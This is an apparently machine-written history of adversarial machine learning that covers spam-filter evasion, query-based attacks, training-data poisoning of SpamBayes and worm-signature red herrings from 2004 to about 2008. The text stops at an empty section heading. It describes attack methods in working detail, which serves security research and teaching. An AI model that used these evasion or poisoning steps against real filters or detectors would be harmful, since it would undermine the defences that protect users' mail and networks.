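# How adversarial machine learning moved from security venues to deep learning conferences after 2014

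## Attacks on learning systems and the two research communities

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers can make learning systems fail and how designers can defend them. A learning system is a program that takes its rules from examples instead of from a programmer. Spam filters, malware detectors and road-sign recognition software in cars all work this way. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the subject by two of its early researchers, traces it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam email past a filter while keeping the email readable.

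For about ten years, most of the people studying attacks on learning systems worked in computer security, data mining and pattern recognition. Then, in 2013 and 2014, researchers found that deep neural networks, the layered models behind modern image recognition, misclassify pictures after changes too small for a person to notice. That discovery drew in the much larger community that publishes at machine learning conferences. Biggio and Roli open their history of the field by correcting the many newcomers who thought it began with this discovery.

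### Two models and two moments of attack

A spam filter can give every word a weight, add up the weights of the words in an email, and block the email if the total is above zero. During training, a program goes through thousands of emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate, and adjusts the weights until the totals agree with the marks as often as possible. The resulting list of weights is the trained model. If the weights are +3 for "winner", +2 for "free", −2 for "meeting" and −1 for "regards", an email with "winner" and "free" in it scores 5, so the filter blocks it.

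An image classifier does the same kind of arithmetic on a larger scale. The model receives a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels as 784 numbers, each between 0 for black and 255 for white. A deep network passes them through several layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step between layers, and produces one score for each class, such as "cup" or "detergent". The class with the highest score becomes the label. Training sets the weights here too, but there may be millions of them, and nobody can tell why a picture scored as it did by reading them, the way one can with the word list.

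In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model alone and changes the input. The spammer writes "w1nner", for which the filter has no weight, and adds "meeting" and "regards" at the bottom. The total falls from 5 to −1 and the email arrives. Biggio and Roli describe the early rule of thumb, which was to change the words with the largest weights first, because those edits move the total furthest and the message stays readable. Their group did something similar to the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, which had learned to recognise 28 kinds of object. They altered the pixels in a photograph of laundry detergent until the system labelled it a cup, though a person would hardly have seen a difference. Deep learning researchers call an input altered like this an adversarial example.

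A poisoning attack comes earlier and corrupts the training data. Our spammer could send many junk messages containing "meeting" and "regards", which recipients would mark as spam. The next round of training would raise the weights of those two words, and the filter would start to block ordinary office mail. Poisoning can also be more selective. An attacker might add pictures of stop signs with a small sticker on them to a training set, labelled "speed limit". The resulting model would recognise signs correctly until someone put that sticker on a real stop sign. Researchers call this a backdoor, and it requires the attacker to influence both the training data and the later input.

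### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

These examples assume that the spammer knew which words had negative weights, could add words freely, and wanted to get one email through. A threat model makes such assumptions explicit by specifying the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Biggio and Roli classify goals by the kind of damage. A spammer who gets one email past a working filter violates its integrity, one who makes the filter useless to everybody violates its availability, and an attacker who extracts private information about the system or its users violates privacy. Capability covers what the attacker can change and within what limits. For instance, a malware writer can edit a program only in ways that keep it malicious, perhaps by adding instructions that never run.

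Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the kind of model, and every weight. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing of this and can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Anything in between is grey-box. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the reference taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) concede that the white-box assumption is very strong, but justify it as a way to test a system against the worst possible adversary. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical. Biggio and Roli caution that even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. Someone attacking a malware detector at least knows that it detects malware, and must have some idea of which program features it uses to know what to change.

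White-box knowledge lets an attacker compute the gradient, a list with one entry for each number in the input. Each entry gives how fast a given score would rise if that number rose a little. If the entry for one pixel is 0.02 and for its neighbour −0.01, then raising the first by one step and lowering the second by one step adds about 0.03 to the score. For the spam filter, the gradient of the total is the list of word weights, which is the same for every email. For a deep network, the gradient differs from picture to picture, but anyone who has the weights can compute it, change the picture slightly in the direction it gives, and repeat.

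Without the weights, an attacker has to estimate the same directions by querying the model. Evans (2018), a security researcher at the University of Virginia, gave figures for both kinds of attack in the talk *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, one black-box attack needed about 60,000 queries on average for each successful picture. A white-box attack on the same collection took 82 steps on average. The two attacks differ in other ways, so these figures illustrate the gap but don't measure it precisely.

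Biggio and Roli write the evasion attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Let x be the original picture, x′ the altered one, k the true class, and f with a subscript the model's score for a class. The attacker looks for the x′ that makes

max over l ≠ k of f_l(x′) − f_k(x′)

as large as possible, while keeping the distance d(x, x′) below some limit. The expression is the lead of the best wrong class over the right one, and the attack has succeeded once it is positive. Without the limit the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the detergent with a photograph of a cup.

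The literature mostly uses three distances to measure how much an input has been changed. L0 counts how many numbers changed. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest single change. The three can give very different values for the same change to a 784-pixel picture.

| Change to the picture | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
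| One pixel by 3, another by 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| One pixel by 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Every pixel by 2 | 784 | 56 | 2 |

A person would miss the change in the last row but might well spot the one in the second, so an L-infinity limit seems a natural way to express "invisible". A change within such a limit is called a norm-bounded perturbation, and papers usually write the limit as epsilon. L0 is the more natural choice for the spam filter because it counts edited words.

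For some attacks, no measure of distance between the original and altered inputs is much use. Evans compared two definitions of an adversarial example, both of which require the altered input to fool the classifier. The first also requires it to lie within a distance epsilon of the original, while the second requires it to behave as the original did, however different it looks. His group worked with malicious PDF files and tested the second condition by opening each altered file in a vulnerable copy of Adobe Reader on a virtual machine to see whether it still did its damage. Evans objected that the distance definition puts a "very unnatural limit on adversary strength", but it is far easier to compute, and any laboratory can apply it to any set of images.

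### Where computer scientists publish, and what reviewers reward

In most sciences a result counts once a journal has printed it, but computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers and print them as proceedings. Springer Nature, which sells proceedings, puts their share of the field's original research in 2012–2016 at 63% in *Why are proceedings so important in computer science?*. The main attraction is speed. An editor of the *Journal of the ACM*, defending the custom in Communications of the ACM, estimated that the papers he handled in six months as chair of one conference would have taken him decades at the journal, because a conference lines up its reviewers before the deadline. However, *The Role of Conference Publications in CS*, a citation count from around 2010, found that journal papers on ten popular topics gathered more citations than conference papers,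 with security the one exception.

A few committees therefore decide, once or twice a year, much of what a field regards as good work. The four leading security conferences are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, USENIX Security, ACM CCS and NDSS, and there are also smaller meetings such as the AISec workshop. The leading machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018), ICML and ICLR, which has focused on deep learning from the start. The two groups differ greatly in scale. NDSS accepted 265 papers for 2026, whereas NeurIPS has grown from fewer than 100 accepted papers in 1987 to about 4,500, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026).

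Security reviewers expect a paper to define its attacker. For its 2027 symposium, USENIX requires machine learning papers to include a threat model that specifies the attacker, the parts of the system under threat, and how general and practical the attack is. One reviewer for the IEEE symposium, in the blog post *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, calls the threat model "the contract between you and your reader". USENIX also requires robustness papers to present a malicious adversary. Work on making models handle random noise better is out of scope, and the chairs may reject it without review. The general USENIX call asks authors to share their code and data or explain why they cannot, and one symposium prize is open only to work with a functioning prototype.

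Reviewers' habits can differ from written rules, though, and these rules date from 2026, so they are weak evidence for what the security community wanted in 2010. For *Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system*, Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had served on the committees of the leading security conferences between 2015 and 2019. Asked how they judge a paper, 19 named novelty, nine named correctness and only three named practicality. A plausible attacker came up mostly when they described reasons to reject a paper, such as having no attack model, no clear security application or no applicability to the real world. Security reviewers may therefore penalize the absence of a believable attacker more than they reward realism for its own sake.

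The evidence on machine learning comes from papers, which show what authors thought would persuade. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes a close reading of 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, covering more than 3,500 sentences, to identify the values used to justify the work. Performance was the most common, appearing in 87% of the papers according to the study's 2021 version, as quoted in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022). Performance usually means a better score on a benchmark, a public dataset that researchers share for testing. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) extended the method to 226,600 abstracts with automatic word-matching and found that fields such as computer vision stress performance, generality and novelty.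 They give no separate result for security. Both communities prize novelty, but they may not mean the same thing by it. In *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018), one researcher complained that nearly every machine learning call for papers demands novelty, and that most people take this to mean a new algorithm or model. One of the security reviewers whom Soneji and colleagues interviewed was equally happy with a new attack.

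Data mining and pattern recognition sit between the two communities. KDD, the main data-mining conference, and ECML PKDD, a European meeting that joins machine learning with data mining, publish general methods, like the machine learning conferences. But many of their datasets come from businesses with real opponents, such as fraudsters and spammers, and KDD has an applied track that accepts papers whose contribution is an observation about data or a system's performance. The journal *Pattern Recognition* has no yearly deadline and publishes applied work on subjects like fingerprints and faces alongside new classifiers. Researchers could publish a study of spammers in these venues without building a working exploit or beating a benchmark. This suited the early work on evasion, and KDD published the 2004 paper on spam.

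### Four ways for a field's centre to move

Whether the centre of adversarial machine learning moved to the deep learning conferences depends on what one counts. Papers are the easiest to count, but NeurIPS has grown about fiftyfold since 1987, so a topic that kept the same share of the programme would still show a large rise in numbers. Shares therefore matter as much as totals, and so does whether the security conferences published less on the subject or only grew more slowly.

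A count of papers would look the same whether the early researchers changed venues or stayed put and were outnumbered by newcomers. A paper's appearance at a machine learning conference also doesn't prove much by itself, since NIPS hosted a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments as early as 2007.

Vassilev and colleagues note that the two communities still use different terms. They use both in their taxonomy, with "evasion attack" for the act and "adversarial example" for the altered input. Terms can also pass from one community to the other. The USENIX rules for 2027, written by and for security researchers, list "adversarial examples" among the attacks in scope and do not mention evasion.

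The last sense, and probably the most consequential, is the standard problem, meaning the task that new students take up by default and on which reviewers expect to see results. It could be a spammer who loses something with every edit to a message, or an image that an attacker may change by at most epsilon. Evans looked through the papers at a 2018 workshop where he was speaking, held with the IEEE security symposium. Six defined adversarial examples by distance and three by behaviour. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that security researchers could adopt the deep learning version of the problem even when they and their papers stayed in security.

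## Spam filters and the attacker's cost, 2004–2006

By 2004 most spam filters that learned from examples were naive Bayes classifiers, and spammers were already getting past them by adding words and disguising spellings. Each time engineers rebuilt the filters by hand, spammers came up with new tricks. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), data-mining researchers at the University of Washington, set out to automate part of this repair work in *Adversarial Classification*, which they presented at KDD.

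Dalvi and colleagues objected that data-mining algorithms assume the source of their data does not react to the algorithm. Existing methods could follow data that changed over time, but not data that changed because of the spam filter. The researchers saw the same problem in fraud detection; in web search, where site owners rearrange pages and links to climb the rankings; and in price comparison, where merchants kept redesigning their sites to block automated shoppers.

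### A game between designer and spammer

They described the problem as a game between the filter's designer and the spammer. The designer gains from each correct decision and loses from each error, and usually loses far more by blocking a legitimate email than by letting spam through. The designer may also have to pay to measure a feature. That cost is negligible for email but would matter in counter-terrorism, where a measurement can require staff and expensive equipment.

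The spammer gains when a spam email gets through and pays for every change. Let W(x, x′) be the cost of turning email x into email x′, which is the sum of the costs of the individual changes, and let U_A be what the spammer earns from the filter's verdict. The spammer looks for the way of altering emails, A, that makes the average of

U_A(verdict on A(x)) − W(x, A(x))

as large as possible. The second term limits the attack, much as the limit on distance does for altered pictures.

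Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing only their own. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one always exists if every change either costs one unit or is impossible. But finding it requires knowing the probability of every possible email, and in general the best known algorithms would take impractically long. They therefore let the players take turns. The designer trains a filter as if nobody were tampering with the mail, the spammer finds the best reply to that filter, and the designer then finds the best reply to the spammer.

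A naive Bayes filter moves first. During training, it counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate email, and weights the word by the logarithm of the ratio of the two frequencies. Words that are more common in spam get positive weights, and words that are more common in legitimate email get negative ones. The method is "naive" because it adds up the weights as though words occurred independently. The filter blocks an email if the total exceeds a threshold, which depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In the experiments, the designer's utility was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a missed spam email. If the utility of blocking a legitimate email is −10, the filter should block only when spam is more than 5.5 times as probable as legitimate mail. If it is −1,000, the figure rises to about 500.

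### The cheapest way past the filter

Suppose a filter flags any message that scores above 0. The word "viagra" adds 2 to the score, "refinance" adds 1, and each good word, meaning one typical of legitimate email, subtracts 1. The spammer's email contains "viagra" and "refinance", so it scores 3. Deleting "viagra" costs the spammer 5, because Viagra is the product on sale. Deleting "refinance" costs 2, and adding a good word costs 1. The spammer has four sensible ways to lower the score to 0 and get past the filter.

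| Changes to the email | Cost |
|---|---|
| Delete "viagra" and "refinance" | 7 |
| Delete "viagra", add one good word | 6 |
| Delete "refinance", add two good words | 4 |
| Add three good words | 3 |

The lowest-cost way to evade the filter is to add three good words, at a cost of 3. A spammer who values delivery at 4 will do this and gain 1. A spammer who values delivery at 2 would lose 1, so they leave the email unchanged and the filter blocks it.

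Dalvi and colleagues call the lowest-cost altered email that passes the filter the minimum cost camouflage. The spammer sends it if it costs less than the gain from getting through, and otherwise sends the original. An email can involve thousands of words, each with its own cost and effect on the score, so there are too many possible alterations to list in a table. Finding the best one includes, as a special case, the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, for which no known method is fast in every case. But an approximate answer is easy to compute after rounding the weights to whole numbers, and Dalvi and colleagues could make it as precise as they liked by rounding less coarsely.

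The example also suggests that a designer can beat a spammer without catching every disguise. If each good word subtracted only a half, evasion would cost at least 6, and the spammer, who values delivery at 4, would give up.

### The designer's reply

The designer can work out the spammer's calculation too. When an email arrives with "viagra", "refinance" and three good words, the designer asks which original emails a spammer would have turned into this one, and adds up their probabilities:

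P_A(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x for which A(x) = x′

Suppose that spam and legitimate mail are equally common, that one spam email in a thousand is the plain version with no good words, and that one in a million contained the three good words from the start. One legitimate email in a million has the same five words. The original filter compares one in a million with one in a million, gets a score of 0 and lets the email through. The new filter also counts the plain emails that a spammer would have disguised, so it compares roughly 1,001 in a million with one in a million and blocks the email. It doesn't need to identify or remove the words the spammer added.

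Dalvi and colleagues tested this on two collections of email. The larger, Ling-Spam, contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. The researchers set the spammer's gain from each delivered spam email at 20. In one scenario the spammer could add words at a cost of 1 each, and in another at 0.1 per character. In a third, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms from a lexical database, at a cost of 1 each.

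With the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam emails before any tampering. When the spammer could add words, it missed all 481, while the adversary-aware filter missed 93. When the spammer could swap words for synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed fewer emails, 408, but the adversary-aware filter missed more, 164, probably because swapping words removes evidence of spam that adding words leaves in the email.

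The new filter also blocked almost no legitimate emails. Dalvi and colleagues argue that a spammer is unlikely to send spam unaltered, so an unaltered email that looks like spam is probably innocent. This is reasonable if the spammer behaves as the model assumes, but the formula implies that the filter would also accept undisguised spam from anyone the designer expected to disguise it. In the example, a designer who puts the value of delivery at 4 assigns zero probability to a spammer sending the plain "viagra" and "refinance" email, so the filter would accept it from a careless spammer. This weakness could not show up in the reported results, because the test spam had already gone through the procedure that the filter was built to expect.

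They also ran repeated rounds between the spammer and the filter on Ling-Spam. The spammer tried to learn the current filter from its verdicts and added the good words that worked best against it. The filter that allowed for the spammer did better than the ordinary one in every round, but the game never settled, and the designer's average gain swung between two values. Once spammers had used a set of words heavily, those words became common in spam and stopped helping. The spammer then switched to other words, and the first set became rare in spam and useful again.

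### Finding the weights by sending test emails

The spammer in Dalvi's model can read every weight in the filter. Lowd and Meek called this unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), also published at KDD. They instead assumed that a spammer could open an account with an email provider, send test messages to it and see which ones the filter blocked, as real spammers could. Lowd was a student at the University of Washington and Meek worked at Microsoft Research.

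They defined the minimal adversarial cost of a filter as the cost of the cheapest message that it accepts. In the worked example, this is 3. The cost of a message x is its weighted difference from the spammer's ideal message, xᵃ:

a(x) = sum over i of a_i × |x_i − xᵃ_i|

Here x_i is the value of feature i, for instance whether a certain word is present, and a_i is the cost of changing it by one unit. Changing the product's name would have a high cost, and changing most other words a low one. The definition covers how hard the filter is to evade, but not what the spammer earns or whether the attack is worthwhile. A type of filter counts as easy to attack if the spammer can find a message at or near the minimal cost using a number of test emails that grows only polynomially, roughly as a fixed power of the number of features.

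In "Adversarial Learning" (2005), Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek proved two results for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. The first covers features that can take any numerical value. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and changes the first into the second one feature at a time until the verdict flips. This gives a pair of messages on either side of the boundary. From there the spammer moves each feature up or down until the verdict flips again. A feature with a large weight needs only a small change, so the distance shows how much that feature counts.

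Once the weights are known, the attack with the lowest cost changes only the feature with the highest weight per unit of cost. In the example, adding a good word moves the score by 1 per unit of cost, deleting "refinance" by 0.5 and deleting "viagra" by 0.4, so the spammer only adds good words. Lowd and Meek showed that this procedure comes as close to the minimal cost as the attacker wants.

The second result covers features that are only present or absent, like words in most spam filters. Adding the same word twice has no extra effect, so the attacker must combine many changes. Determining whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Yet the attacker does not need to know this for every word. Lowd and Meek's algorithm starts from an accepted message and undoes every difference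 from the ideal spam email that it can without the message being blocked. It then tries to replace two of the remaining changes with one new change, and repeats both steps until neither works.

If every change has the same cost, the algorithm's message contains at most twice the minimum number of changes. If some accepted message had fewer than half as many, its best change would have to move the score more than the two weakest changes in the algorithm's message combined, and the algorithm would already have replaced those two with that one.

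They tried the second algorithm on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up weights but fits them all together instead of setting each word's weight separately. The attacker did not know the filters' 290,000 features and worked from 23,000 dictionary words. The median attack needed 23 changed words and about 261,000 test emails against naive Bayes, and 10 words and 119,000 test emails against maximum entropy. In half of the successful runs the cost was within 17% of the minimum, and it was never more than 50% above it.

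These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a pair of messages to start from, which were 16% of those against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could avoid this by starting from different emails, but did not test the idea. The larger problem is that sending a quarter of a million test emails to disguise one message would be a large expense, which the formal model leaves out.

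Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) later extended the theory to other kinds of filter in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*. They pointed out that an attacker can evade a filter without reconstructing it. The attacker tracks two costs, one at which some message is known to get through and a lower one at which none does, and uses test queries to narrow the gap between them. This works whenever either the accepted or the blocked messages form a convex set, a region without dents or holes. Reconstructing the whole boundary of such a classifier can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features.

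### Good words

Also in 2005, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* studied an attack that takes less effort for large mailings, in which the spammer adds the same list of good words to every email. The paper appeared at the Conference on Email and Anti-Spam, a specialist meeting, and measured each attack by the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam past the filter.

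Some attacks used no test emails. Adding random dictionary words backfired, because so many spammers already did this that a random word was more typical of spam than of legitimate mail. Common English words helped a little, but the attack usually took more than a thousand of them. The lists that worked best contained words that were frequent in ordinary text and rare in spam. Against naive Bayes, 112 words chosen by comparing Reuters news articles with public spam were enough. Against maximum entropy, the same Reuters list was the worst of four, and the attack took 735 words. A spammer who sends no test emails cannot know which list suits the filter.

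The results soon reached the anti-spam industry. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, published in Virus Bulletin in 2006, cited the finding that random or common words did not work against a naive Bayes filter.

A spammer who could test emails against the filter needed far fewer words to get past it. Lowd and Meek compared a quick search, which stops once it has enough good words, with a slower one that looks for the best ones.

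| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No test emails, best word list | 112 words | 149 words |
| Quick search | 59 words, 3,083 test emails | 20 words, 4,262 test emails |
| Search for the best words | 29 words, 61,982 test emails | 9 words, 68,987 test emails |

On unaltered mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam emails than naive Bayes. But it gave a few words very large weights, and adding the single best good word closed 63% of the gap between a typical blocked email's score and the score it needed to get through. Against naive Bayes, the best word closed 13% of the gap. Lowd and Meek trained another version of the maximum entropy filter with smaller weights, and the spammer then needed 60% to 100% more words, just as halving the weight of a good word raised the number needed in the worked example. Even so, the retrained filter was easier to evade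 than naive Bayes.

The paper also came closer than the other two to addressing the cost of an attack in practice. Lowd and Meek wrote that sending 100,000 test emails is reasonable if the good words will get 10 million emails past a filter, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often on recent mail, including the altered spam. The quick search had cut the amount of spam blocked by the maximum entropy filter by 99.8%, but after retraining, both filters blocked about as much as they had before any attack. This was a preliminary test in which the filter was trained on the spammer's current word list and then tested on the same list. A spammer who found new words before the next retraining would have done better. Lowd and Meek assumed, and said they hoped, that the filter can be retrained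 faster than spammers can find new words.

### Invented prices and well-informed players

None of these papers measured what an attack costs a real spammer. Dalvi and colleagues set a gain of 20 per delivered email and a cost of 1 per word, neither based on data about spammers, and Lowd and Meek's experiments treated every word as equally expensive. The attacker's decision depends on these numbers, as the spammers who value delivery at 4 and at 2 show. Dalvi and colleagues argued that each side could probably make a rough guess at the other's costs and gains, but they did not check how much a bad guess would hurt. Researchers did not try to measure real attackers' costs until much later.

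*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) partly answers this objection. It returned to attacker costs for problems such as fraud detection, after most researchers had dropped them in favour of limits on the size of a change. It points out that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs. A filter that holds against a spammer who pays 1 per word also holds against one who pays 2, because the first can afford every attack that the second can. This argument works for filters trained to resist every attack within a budget, but not for the 2004 filter, which predicts one particular disguise for each email. If the designer sets the price too low, that filter may predict disguises that the spammer never makes and let the plain email through.

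Dalvi's model also assumed that the spammer knew every weight and the designer knew the spammer's costs and gains, but that the spammer did not know the designer would respond. In their paper on good words, Lowd and Meek called these assumptions about the spammer unrealistic. Their own attacker knew less, but in the proofs could still send any combination of features to the filter. They called this an idealisation, since a list of features cannot always be turned back into an email.

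*Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) tested how spam filters perform when the designer is wrong about the spammer. The experiment used 4,601 emails described by 54 words and allowed the spammer to add one word. One filter assumed a single value for the spammer's estimate of the chance of detection, as a standard game-theoretic model would. The other allowed for a range of values. When the simulated spammer behaved as expected, the two filters were about equally accurate. When the spammer's estimate was far from the assumed value, the first filter lost accuracy, while the second stayed above 87% throughout. However, the spammer's gain and cost per word were again invented, and the designer's range for the cost was centred on the true value. The experiment therefore shows that allowing for uncertainty about the spammer's beliefs helps, but it gives little evidence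 about what happens when the designer is wrong about the spammer's costs.

All of these models also assume a fixed list of things a spammer can do. In 2005, according to Biggio and Roli, spammers began putting their message in an attached picture, where a filter that reads only text could not find it. A model that considers only changes to the words of an email could not have predicted this move. Spammers sent large amounts of image spam in 2006 and 2007. When filter makers responded with software that extracts text from pictures, spammers covered the pictures with random noise to confuse it.

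## Poisoned training data and the field's own workshops, 2006–2013

The only defence that worked for Lowd and Meek was to retrain the spam filter often on recent mail. But spammers write much of that mail, so retraining regularly gives them a chance to influence the filter. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues wrote that the earliest theoretical work they knew of on this problem was a 1993 paper by Kearns and Li. That paper proved that a learner can in general keep its error rate to at most ε only if the attacker controls less than ε/(1 + ε) of the training data. For an error rate of 5%, the limit is about 4.8% of the data. The theorem doesn't show how to attack any particular system, and security researchers started to work that out in 2006.

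### Three ways to classify an attack

Barreno and his co-authors, computer scientists at Berkeley, presented their paper at ASIACCS, a security symposium. Their running example was an intrusion detector, a program that flags network traffic resembling a break-in. They classified attacks on such a system along three axes.

The first axis is the attacker's influence. In a causative attack, the attacker changes what the detector learns, for instance by sending traffic that will end up in its training data. In an exploratory attack, the attacker probes the trained detector without affecting its training, as Lowd and Meek's spammer did with test emails. Biggio and Roli note that these are now better known as poisoning and evasion, although "exploratory" also covers an attacker who only wants to learn about the model.

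The second axis is whether the attack damages integrity or availability. An integrity attack makes the detector classify an intrusion as normal traffic, while an availability attack might make it reject so many legitimate web connections that the administrator switches it off.

The third axis is specificity, which Barreno and colleagues treated as a sliding scale from targeted attackers, who need one particular break-in to succeed, to indiscriminate attackers, who will accept any. For causative attacks, the second and third axes give four combinations.

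| Causative attack | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | The detector accepts one chosen intrusion | The detector becomes unusable for one person or service |
| Indiscriminate | The detector accepts at least one intrusion, no matter which | The detector becomes unusable for everyone |

They also listed possible defences, which they called speculative. A designer could limit the complexity of the model the program learns, so that a few odd examples affect it less, but a program that is harder for an attacker to influence also learns less from legitimate data. A designer could also keep a set of known intrusions and check after each round of training that the detector still catches them.

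### The cost of moving a detector

Barreno and colleagues worked out how much effort a causative attack on a deliberately simple detector takes. The detector treats each event as a point and takes the average of its training points as the centre of normal behaviour. It accepts any new point within a distance R of the centre, adds it to the training data and recomputes the centre. The attacker wants it to accept an intrusion that lies well outside this region. The best strategy is to place a point where the line from the centre to the intrusion crosses the edge of the region. The detector accepts the point, the centre moves towards the intrusion, and the attacker repeats the step.

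If the detector has no other data, the first point moves the centre by R. The second moves it by R/2, because the detector averages it with the first, and the third moves it by R/3. Moving the centre by five times R takes 83 points, and ten times R takes 12,367. Each point the attacker adds makes later points move the centre less, so the number of points needed grows exponentially with the distance.

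Legitimate training data holds it back too. If the detector starts with N legitimate points, moving the centre by D times R takes at least

N × (e^D − 1)

points. With 1,000 legitimate points, the attacker needs about 1,700 to move the centre by R and about 19,000 to move it by three times R.

The bound applies to an attacker who knows everything about the detector and supplies all the data after the start. A real detector would also receive legitimate traffic, which should make the attack harder. But the bound assumes that the detector never discards data. A detector that drops old data to keep up with changing traffic has fewer points holding its centre in place.

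### Worms with false clues

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers by exploiting a flaw in their software. Network operators block worms with signatures, which are byte patterns that identify them. Polygraph, a research system, generated signatures automatically. One of its methods collected samples of a worm, found the byte strings that occurred in every sample, and blocked traffic containing all of them. The method relied on the fact that a worm's author can scramble most of the program from copy to copy but must keep the few bytes that trigger the flaw.

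Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph* (2006), attacked Polygraph's method by adding useless strings, which they called red herrings, to the worm. In the simplest version, the attacker puts the same 400 strings in every copy. Polygraph finds them in all its samples, so its signature requires all 400. The attacker then releases copies with one string missing, which get through until Polygraph collects one and corrects the signature. The attacker then drops another string, and can do this 400 times.

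Newsome and his co-authors simulated a worm that picks addresses at random, with a million vulnerable machines and 1,000 addresses that the defenders monitor. On average, the worm reaches about one in a thousand of the vulnerable machines by the time it hits one monitored address. They assumed that Polygraph needs five samples to find the correct signature of an ordinary scrambled worm, so the worm infects 4,990 machines, or 0.5%. With the red herrings, Polygraph needs 400 samples, and the worm infects 330,000 machines, or 33%. The simulation favoured the defenders because every new signature reached the whole network instantly.

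This attacker has to notice each new signature to know when to drop the next string. The attacker can avoid that by including each string in each copy with a probability of, say, 0.995. After 200 samples, about 147 of the 400 strings will have appeared in every sample, so the signature requires those 147. Only 48% of new copies contain all of them, so about half still get through. The researchers built this version from a real exploit against a web server, hiding the 400 strings in the 800 bytes of padding that the exploit already needed. The measured results matched the formula.

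Polygraph labelled every sample in these attacks correctly, because they were all real copies of the worm, so more careful labelling does not help against red herrings. It can prevent the earlier attack by Perdisci and colleagues, who got Polygraph to label harmless traffic as worm samples.

Red herrings did not work against Polygraph's other method, a naive Bayes classifier, because it set its threshold using only innocent traffic. Against it, Newsome and colleagues proposed choosing strings that occur together in a small share of innocent requests, perhaps 5%, and putting a random selection of them in each copy of the worm. Innocent requests with all of the strings then score higher than the worm, so the operator must either block those requests or let every copy through.

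Several such attacks on worm signature learning appeared within a few years. The timeline in *Limits of Learning-based Signature*, a talk at NDSS, lists *Paragraph* among them. The talk also gave lower bounds on how quickly any signature learner can find the right signature when an adversary is present.

### Making a spam filter block real mail

Two years later, some of the Berkeley researchers turned to SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described an attacker who wants the filter to block legitimate mail. If enough of that mail goes missing, the user has to turn the filter off or search the spam folder, and sees the spam either way.

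SpamBayes gives each word a score from 0 for legitimate to 1 for spam. Ignoring a correction for rare words, the score is the share of spam emails that contain the word, divided by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate emails that contain it. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 emails of each kind, and "quarterly" occurs in 10 legitimate emails and no spam, so it scores 0. If an attacker sends 101 emails containing "quarterly" and the user marks them as spam, the score rises to 0.91. The attacker can raise the scores of thousands of words by putting a whole dictionary into each email.

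Nelson and colleagues restricted their attacker in two ways. The attacker could write anything in the body of an email but had no control over the headers, and the filter always learned the attack emails as spam. The second restriction makes the attack more believable because the attacker doesn't need to trick anyone into mislabelling an email.

They tested the attack on a public collection of real emails, with a training set of 10,000. An attack using the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups, worked better than one using an English dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack took more effort than the 1% figure suggests, because the emails were so long that 204 of them contained 6.4 times as many words as the original training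 set. The researchers acknowledged that an attack with fewer words would probably be harder to detect.

A competitor for a contract might prefer to block one particular email, such as a rival's bid. The attacker sends spam containing words the bid is likely to include, like the names of the rival's products and staff. This experiment added 300 attack emails to a training set of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target email, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. The 60% figure is rough because there were only 20 target emails.

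The researchers also proposed a defence that trains the filter on a small sample of mail with and without each new email, and rejects the email if including it causes many more errors on other messages. In a small test, this caught every dictionary email and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam emails. It failed against the attack that targets a single email, because the targeted email has not arrived yet and the test can't measure the effect on it.

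### Slow poisoning of a network monitor

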